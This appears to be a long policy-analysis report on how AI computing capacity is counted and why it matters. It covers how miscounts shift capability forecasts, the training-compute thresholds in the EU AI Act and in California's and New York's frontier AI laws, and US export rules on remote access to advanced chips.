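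For past compute, they use OpenAI's research and development spending from 2018 to 2025, taken from its tax returns and Epoch AI's data. They convert dollars to FLOP with assumptions about chips, prices and utilisation. They leave out inference, so they don't have to decide whom to credit with the models Microsoft hosts. For future compute, they use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. After 2030, they hold growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

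On these projections, OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If γ declines as compute grows, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

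The proportional rule is more useful than the dates. AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon was rising slightly faster than a trajectory that reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. On that path, the paper's 2029 baseline for a one-month horizon is too late. The projections also come from OpenAI, which has a reason to show investors fast growth. If the company falls short of them, the slowdown starts earlier and the delays lengthen.

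The model assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could change the result much more, and the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. *AI 2027* depends on rapid progress of roughly this kind, so the two forecasts differ on what requires more compute.

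The two forecasts also differ on how compute is used. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research and development compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. With half of OpenAI's compute going to research and development, training takes 5% of the total, an eighth of Dean's 40%. Using 5% in the Agent-1 calculation gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The exact match is a coincidence, and the boundary between training and experiments may not be the same in both forecasts. But a factor of eight is larger than almost any error in counting chips.

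A miscount affects this model differently from Dean's. If every yearly figure for OpenAI were 25% too high, the growth rate, and so the forecast, would stay the same. An error at only one end of the series would change both. Microsoft's early discount to OpenAI may have caused such an error. Suppose OpenAI paid $10 million for every $26 million of compute at market prices, as in the earlier illustration, for all of its compute in 2018, and that the conversion from spending to compute used market prices. Its compute that year would then have been 2.6 times the estimate. The paper finds that compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. Correcting the 2018 figure would lower compute growth to about 2.9-fold a year, and each future increase in compute would imply about 13% more horizon growth.

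### How long two companies can outgrow the world

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the rest of the industry only until they use most of its compute. In its example, the two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ = 84%

The arithmetic is right. The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% after 4.8 years. Soon afterwards, the two companies' compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips. Counting compute by owner would miss this problem, because the two companies own almost none today.

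The starting share is less certain than a round 20% suggests. With the same growth rates, other ways of counting at the end of 2025 give:

| Compute counted | Starting share | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies, as a share of chips sold | 15% | 5.9 |
| Two companies, as a share of running chips, one-quarter lag | 18% | 5.1 |
| The same, plus Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models | 21% | 4.6 |
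| Two companies, as a share of running chips, two-quarter lag | 24% | 4.1 |
| All five leading developers, one-quarter lag | 38% | 2.6 |

Shares change again when measured in power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic, with 3.3 GW together, would have had 11% of that. The difference between the two measures may come partly from cooling and other facility loads in the world figure. It also comes from chip efficiency. China's share is 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, because its chips do less work per watt.

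Growth rates matter more than any of these choices. From a starting share of 20%:

| Annual growth of the two companies | Annual growth of the world | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| 4× | 2.2× | 2.3 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3× | Never |

Epoch AI warns that there is too little data to establish a stable trend in either rate. The world total roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that growth of 70% a year in spending, with chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective, suggests growth between twofold and threefold. Europe 2031 is more pessimistic and expects growth to slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the lithography machines that make advanced chips. It says this is in line with forthcoming work by AI Futures Project, whose 2025 forecast it otherwise follows.

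The two companies' growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer, and that investors will want returns from one step before they pay for the next. If growth does slow, the companies might never reach 80%, but forecasts that extend their recent growth would still be wrong.

The 80% figure is generous because much of the world's compute isn't for sale. Google and Meta need many of their chips for advertising and recommendations, and other customers have long contracts. Epoch AI acknowledges this but points out that the leading labs can sometimes buy out capacity that others were using, as Anthropic did at Colossus. If the two companies could get at most half of the world's compute, they would go from an 18% share to that limit in about 3.5 years.

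After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. If cost-effectiveness improved by 30% a year, spending on chips and data centres would have to triple every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so spending would be over $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

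A limit on total compute would not immediately stop training runs from growing. Epoch AI expects the largest single runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, at most about 4% of the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for the world in 2031. A developer whose total compute no longer grew faster than the industry's could still give a larger share of it to one run, leaving less for its experiments or its customers.

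### How far a miscount moves a date

Suppose a forecast predicts that a developer will reach some milestone once it has a given amount of compute. If the developer's compute multiplies by g each year and the count is wrong by a factor of k, the predicted date moves by:

shift in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The shifts below use miscounts from the earlier cases.

| Miscount | Factor | Shift at 4× growth | Shift at 2× growth |
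|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Microsoft's hosting to OpenAI's fleet | 1.25 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Reading OpenAI's facility power as IT power, at a ratio of 1.4 | 1.4 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Any error of a factor of two | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Giving DeepMind all of Google's chips | 3.2 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Treating Anthropic's contracted power as running | 10.6 | 20 months | 41 months |

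When compute grows fourfold a year, miscounting it by a factor of two shifts a forecast by six months, which matters less than most forecasters' uncertainty about what a given amount of compute will achieve. If limits on further expansion slow growth to twofold a year, the same error shifts the forecast by a full year, so careful counting will matter more.

An error in the estimated growth rate compounds over time. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches 64 times its starting level in three years. If it grows threefold a year, it reaches only 27 times that level in three years and needs about nine more months to reach 64. Over five years, the totals are 1,024 and 243 times the starting level, and the delay is almost 16 months.

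A small miscount can distort the estimated growth rate if it affects only one of the dates being compared. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method. If an analyst left Microsoft's machines out of the 2024 figure but included them in the 2025 figure, growth would appear to be 5.7-fold. Over three years, a forecast using that rate would multiply compute by 183 instead of 93. If the same 25% error applied to every year, it would shift the date at which the forecast reaches a given level of compute by two months.

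Anthropic's apparent 5.7-fold growth in 2025 carries this risk because its two year-end figures come from different methods. The 90% range for the 2024 figure alone is consistent with growth of anywhere from 4.0- to 8.2-fold. Forecasters should estimate both years by one method, even a less accurate one, before using this growth rate.

A constant error in counting compute sometimes cancels out. If a forecaster uses past models to estimate how much compute a milestone requires, and uses the same inflated count to predict when a developer will have that much, both figures are too high by the same factor and the predicted date doesn't change. The error affects the forecast when the forecaster compares companies whose compute was counted by different rules. AI Futures Project estimates that the leading American companies are zero to two months apart, so miscounting one company's compute by 25%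 is enough to reverse their order.

Among the most damaging errors in a long-range forecast are calculating growth from inconsistent counts and making a wrong assumption about how a developer divides its compute. Confusing contracted capacity with running capacity, or a parent company's chips with its lab's, is equally serious but easier to avoid. Including or excluding cloud-hosted inference makes little difference if the rule stays the same. Capacity that a supplier can withdraw needs a separate scenario.

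Better chip counts can't correct estimates of how a company divides its compute, which outsiders can seldom observe. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies make verified disclosures of how they allocate their compute, as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Forecasters could use these disclosures to replace assumptions like Dean's 40%.

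## Laws that count the computation used to train a model

Some AI laws place extra safety duties on a developer if the number of operations used to train a model passes a threshold. Each operation counts the same whether the developer owned the chip, rented it or was given it. Computing capacity matters only indirectly, because a developer with a very large number of chips stays below the threshold if it trains only small models.

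### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The heavier duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

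The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the method of counting. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for treating a model as general-purpose, if it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, so it may have changed since July 2025.

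A developer has to estimate the total compute before its main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure and the method. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute, but it bears the burden of proof.

As a general rule, the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply the rule as follows:

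| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a parent model from which the new model is distilled | No |
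| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

This total is much smaller than the compute a developer needs to produce a model. The Apertus 1.5 team, for example, received 9 million GPU-hours but logged only about 2 million in production runs. Converting a whole grant or cloud bill into FLOP would therefore overstate the legal total. Counting only the developer's own machines could understate it, because in a project like INTELLECT-2, volunteers' computers generate the attempts the model learns from, and under the general rule that work should count too.

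### Estimating the total from hardware or architecture

Developers may choose their own method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two approaches, the first of which is the usual hardware calculation. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak FLOP/s and their utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 H100-hours. At a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold.

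The alternative is to calculate the operations from the model's architecture. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 24 trillion tokens. This estimate uses only the parameter and token counts, so a developer on borrowed machines can conveniently make it without information from the supplier. But it covers only the training passes, so the developer has to separately add the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

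All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Because repeated calculations don't count, the utilisation rate should leave them out. If a run uses several types of chip, the guidelines call for averaging their peak performance, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That gives the right answer only if utilisation is similar across the types.

The rule counts the computation used to train Apertus even though a public grant supplied it and the team received no computing bill. The largest Apertus model took an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would have needed about 47% utilisation to reach the threshold of 10²⁵. The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life cycle, so further training adds to the total. If the 1.5 million GPU-hours in the main training stages of Apertus 1.5 continued that model at the original run's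 utilisation, they would bring the total to about 8.0 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold.

### When someone else trains or modifies the model

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that commissions another to train a model and then releases the model itself is therefore the provider, even if it never had access to the chips used for training. A website that hosts a model uploaded by its developer is not the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but the European Commission decides case by case.

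A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

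Not knowing how much compute the original model took can make the test stricter. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company isn't a provider. If it has no way to find out the original compute, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same work makes it a provider with the systemic-risk duties.

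When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online interface, on chips the developer controls, it is unclear which of them has modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be an important factor. The customer may therefore not count as the modifier, even though it chose the data and paid for the work.

The Commission expects few modifications to pass the one-third mark at present. The rule is meant for a future in which companies spend much more compute on adapting existing models.

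### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its original run has ended.

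Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large" frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. Google's revenue therefore counts for Google DeepMind. The source of a developer's chips doesn't matter, so a start-up that rents chips from Microsoft doesn't take on Microsoft's revenue unless Microsoft controls it. A minority stake counts only if it gives Microsoft control.

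New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state amended it in early 2026, before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of compute. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test as California and applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

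The act does not cover companies that only host or use other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The location of rented chips could matter, because the act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. It is unclear whether either exemption would cover a private company that trained a model on Empire AI's machines.

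Neither state's definition includes a counting method or margin of error like the Commission's. The state laws are also less clear than Europe's rules about how to treat commissioned training. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute. "Initiated" could cover a company that orders a model from a contractor, but the words "intends to use" suggest lawmakers had unfinished training runs in mind.

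The rule on modifications leaves a similar gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ more to modify it. The combined total is above 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much. On a literal reading, the model may be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer, but a regulator could argue that the second company's total includes the original run.

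### Thresholds in money

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Inside Global Tech describes the cost threshold as a way to exclude small companies.

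The text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA bases the cost of training compute on "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assesses them, rather than on what the developer paid. Donated or discounted compute would therefore have counted at its full market price. The same prices determined the maximum penalty for violations that caused or threatened serious harm, which was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer with donated chips could have been fined a percentage of a cost it never paid.

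The RAISE Act's original wording is less clear about free compute. The New York State Senate text defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute", calculated at the average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States. If a developer bought compute at a discount, it incurred a cost, which is recalculated at market prices. But a developer that received all its compute free arguably incurred no cost to recalculate.

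On that reading, a developer could train a model on $150 million of donated compute without reaching the threshold, but if it paid the donor one dollar for the same chips, the whole $150 million might count. Lawmakers probably did not want this. The alternative is to treat the market-price formula as the complete definition, so that the donated run also counts as $150 million. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, takes this view and calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". That praise is fair for rented compute, but the wording is less clear about donated compute.

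The definition of a large developer made the problem worse. It covered a person that had trained a frontier model and "has spent" more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The word "spent" does not clearly cover compute that a developer received as a gift. The 2026 amendment removed the cost tests before any court had to decide whether it did.

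An early New York State Assembly version of the bill referred to average market prices, and the word "published" was added later. Published prices are easier to check, but they leave out the private discounts large customers get, so using them would have brought more developers under the law.

### One training run on three sources

A hypothetical developer trains a text model for 100 days on 32,000 H100s. It rents half of them at half the market price, receives a quarter as a donation and owns the rest. All the chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak. The market price is $1.60 per GPU-hour, the top of the range for large contracts in 2025. The developer's own chips cost $1 per GPU-hour to own and run.

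32,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Source | H100s | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | At market price | Paid by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | 16,000 | 38.4 million | 5.47 × 10²⁵ | $61 million | $31 million |
| Donated | 8,000 | 19.2 million | 2.73 × 10²⁵ | $31 million | 0 |
| Owned | 8,000 | 19.2 million | 2.73 × 10²⁵ | $31 million | $19 million |
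| Total | 32,000 | 76.8 million | 1.09 × 10²⁶ | $123 million | $50 million |

The tests give these results:

| Test | Amount that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.09 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ operations | 1.09 × 10²⁶ | Frontier model |
| California and New York, $500 million revenue | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | Depends on the company, not the run |
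| SB 1047, $100 million at market prices | $123 million | Covered |
| Original RAISE Act, if gifts count | $123 million | Covered |
| Original RAISE Act, if gifts don't count | $92 million | Not covered |
| Hypothetical test of $100 million actually paid | $50 million | Not covered |

Whether the American laws apply to the run depends on the donated chips. Without them, the run comes to 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold of 10²⁶ but still about eight times the European one. If the developer then used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed 10²⁶ even without the donated chips.

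Utilisation is just as important when the total is this close to the legal threshold. If the chips averaged 36% of their peak instead of 40%, the full run would be about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer would have no duties under either state's law. An error of that size is well within the 30% margin that the Commission accepts.

The results of the money tests change even more easily. At $1.30 per GPU-hour, the bottom of the same price range, the whole run costs $99.8 million and SB 1047 doesn't cover it. At $3, it costs $230 million and the original RAISE Act covers it even without the gift, although the number of operations is the same in each case. A developer could also have changed the result by starting before a price increase, because both texts fixed the price at the start of training.

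### Why use training compute at all?

Lawmakers want to identify the most capable models, and they use training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can easily estimate. Developers also know this number before training, since they have to reserve the chips. A test score is available only after the model exists, when it may be too late for some precautions.

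The threshold also avoids most of the disputes in the earlier cases, because it doesn't depend on who owns the chips, what they cost or who can take them back. The developer needs records of either its GPU-hours or the model's parameters and training tokens, and it can usually keep these even if the machines are donated.

One objection is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less training. If efficiency grows 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, as the studies behind *GATE* suggest, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ in three years. A model trained with that much compute would fall below the American thresholds and perhaps the European one, despite being as capable as a model those laws cover today. Distillation can also keep a capable model below the European threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the parent model's training.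 The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended definition has no such clause.

*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a draft of the California bill that would have addressed the problem by also covering any model expected to match what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2024. This amounted to a threshold in effective compute, so it would have kept pace with better methods. But developers would have had to predict a model's abilities before training it, and two honest developers could have disagreed. Legislators replaced it with the price test, which made the problem worse because, as computing gets cheaper, more runs above 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law. SB 1047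 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold but not the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation.

The EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In California, from 2027, a state department will review the definitions each year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The European approach deals better with dangerous models below the threshold because the Commission can designate a single model without waiting for a new law. But it compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, so a model that is just as dangerous as before could stop qualifying as the leading models improve. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and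 may need further legislation.

The other objection is that training totals leave out inference, the computation used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates more text before answering, so a developer could keep training below a threshold and make up part of the difference in capability when the model runs.

If laws also counted inference, a model's total would grow with use, so a weak but popular model would eventually cross any threshold. Regulators would also have to decide who is responsible for computation on a cloud company's machines, the same question that makes OpenAI's fleet hard to count. A better approach is to use training compute only to select models for closer examination, then test each one with as much inference as its users could realistically afford.

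## Rules that count chips by owner, host or customer

A law on training compute can ignore who owns the chips, but a law on computing capacity has to specify whose capacity it covers. It can apply to the company that owns the chips, the country that hosts them or the customer that uses them. The United States has tried all three since 2023.

### The 2023 order on large clusters

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set other criteria, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

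The order didn't specify a number format for this threshold. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 101,000 in 16-bit. The largest cluster OpenAI used in 2024, which Dean put at about 100,000 H100s, was about twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic and just below it in 16-bit.

The three verbs cover buying, building and holding a cluster, but not renting time on one. If the order applied to Colossus today, SpaceX would have to report it. Anthropic might not have to, although a tenant that controls a whole site could arguably "possess" it. Several companies might have to report the same machines, for example if one built the cluster and another operated it. Officials could have used the locations to find such duplicates.

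Other parts of the order covered tenants. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its training activities, whoever owned the chips. For foreign tenants, the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained a large model on their machines, and would collect similar reports from foreign resellers. The resellers would also have to verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

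Under these duties, the government would have learned who held the large clusters and who was training the largest models, but not how much capacity each developer could use. An American company that rented 60,000 H100s only to serve customers would not have had to report as a user, and its supplier would not have had to name it.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that kept this division, with developers and cluster holders in one proposal and cloud companies in another. It had not finalised either when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another order that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

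### Chips that a company could rent but not buy

Export controls have lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with compliance generally due by 15 May 2025.

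The rule would have sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have imported chips fairly freely, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained largely shut out. A company's headquarters would also have mattered, because a cloud company from an allied country could have got approval to build data centres in the quota countries if it kept most of its computing power in allied ones.

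After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept an October 2023 control that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement applies to these entities wherever in the world they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

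A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy these chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could apparently rent them in a data centre owned by someone else. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a jump in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the supplier doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

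Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings on one such arrangement. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly rented 32 GB200 systems in Indonesia, containing about 2,300 Nvidia chips. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is about 5,800 H100e. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

### The November 2026 rule

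A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to remote customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

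The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750. Because TPP is weighted by bits, a chip that runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit gets the same score in both, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order.

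This is a low threshold for a frontier developer. Running for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. INF Tech's reported contract was more than seven times the threshold.

The same rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Whether a shipment needs a licence can therefore depend on the location, the owner or the customer:

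| Location of the chips | Owner | Customer renting more than 12 million TPP | Licence | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German | German | No | – |
| Germany | German | Chinese | Yes | Customer |
| Malaysia | American | American | No, but monthly reports | Owner |
| Malaysia | American | Chinese | Yes | Customer |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian | Yes | Location |
| Malaysia | Chinese | Any | Yes | Owner |

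Whether an operator needs authorisation can change after the chips are delivered. If an operator in Germany replaces a German tenant with a Chinese one, it needs authorisation even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

The rule also covers indirect access, including by a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, so an exporter has to check more than who signed the rental contract. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control them. An analyst should treat Colossus similarly, counting each chip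 for the last company in the chain.

Whether computing power counts also depends on its use. Computing power that a Chinese retailer or social media company uses exclusively for recommendations is exempt, subject to a report, but the same chips would count in full if the company rented them to train a language model.

### A fixed amount or a share

BIS also claims that its 2023 control already covered some rentals. In its view, chips were "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable", and the claims are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not an export.

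The old and new tests can give opposite results. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and rents 40,000 to a Chinese company. The customer has only 40% of the site, so the older control doesn't apply on that ground, but 40,000 H100s is more than 50 times the new threshold. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to the same company, the customer is below the new threshold but has more than half of the site, so it meets only the older test.

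A fixed number of chips is a better threshold for limiting what a customer can train, because 40,000 chips can do the same work whatever share of a data centre they make up. The customer's share is better evidence of why someone built the data centre. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that Nvidia uses a share in its own sales policy and won't sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

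### Whether BIS has the authority

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The 2018 law behind it lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the rule appears to extend this authority to a service provided by foreign companies. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

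The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS criticises the Senate's version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

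As of 2 December 2026, the act was still a bill. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The BIS rule applies in the meantime, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change it.

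The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) position on remote access may also depend on who is directing the agency. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### One country, three totals

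National totals also depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. In a hypothetical example with three countries, cloud companies from country A own 100,000 H100e at home and rent 30,000 of them to developers from country B. The cloud companies own another 40,000 in country C and rent them all to developers from B. Companies from B own and use 20,000 at home, and companies from C own and use 10,000 at home.

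| Count by | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 170,000 |
| Owner's nationality | 140,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 170,000 |
| User's nationality | 70,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 170,000 |

Country B has the fewest chips on its territory, but its companies use the most. Each row adds up to the same world total, so the figures used to compare countries should all come from one row.

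China's published total is a count by owner. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI counts the chips it infers were sold to companies based in China. These are mainly Huawei's chips and Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with American export controls. They make up about 5% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100e.

That figure leaves out smuggled chips, so it understates what Chinese companies own. It also leaves out chips they rent abroad, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. INF Tech's 5,800 H100e would add 0.6% to the Chinese total, but 50 contracts of that size would add almost 30%. Epoch AI doesn't count chips by location, although it thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

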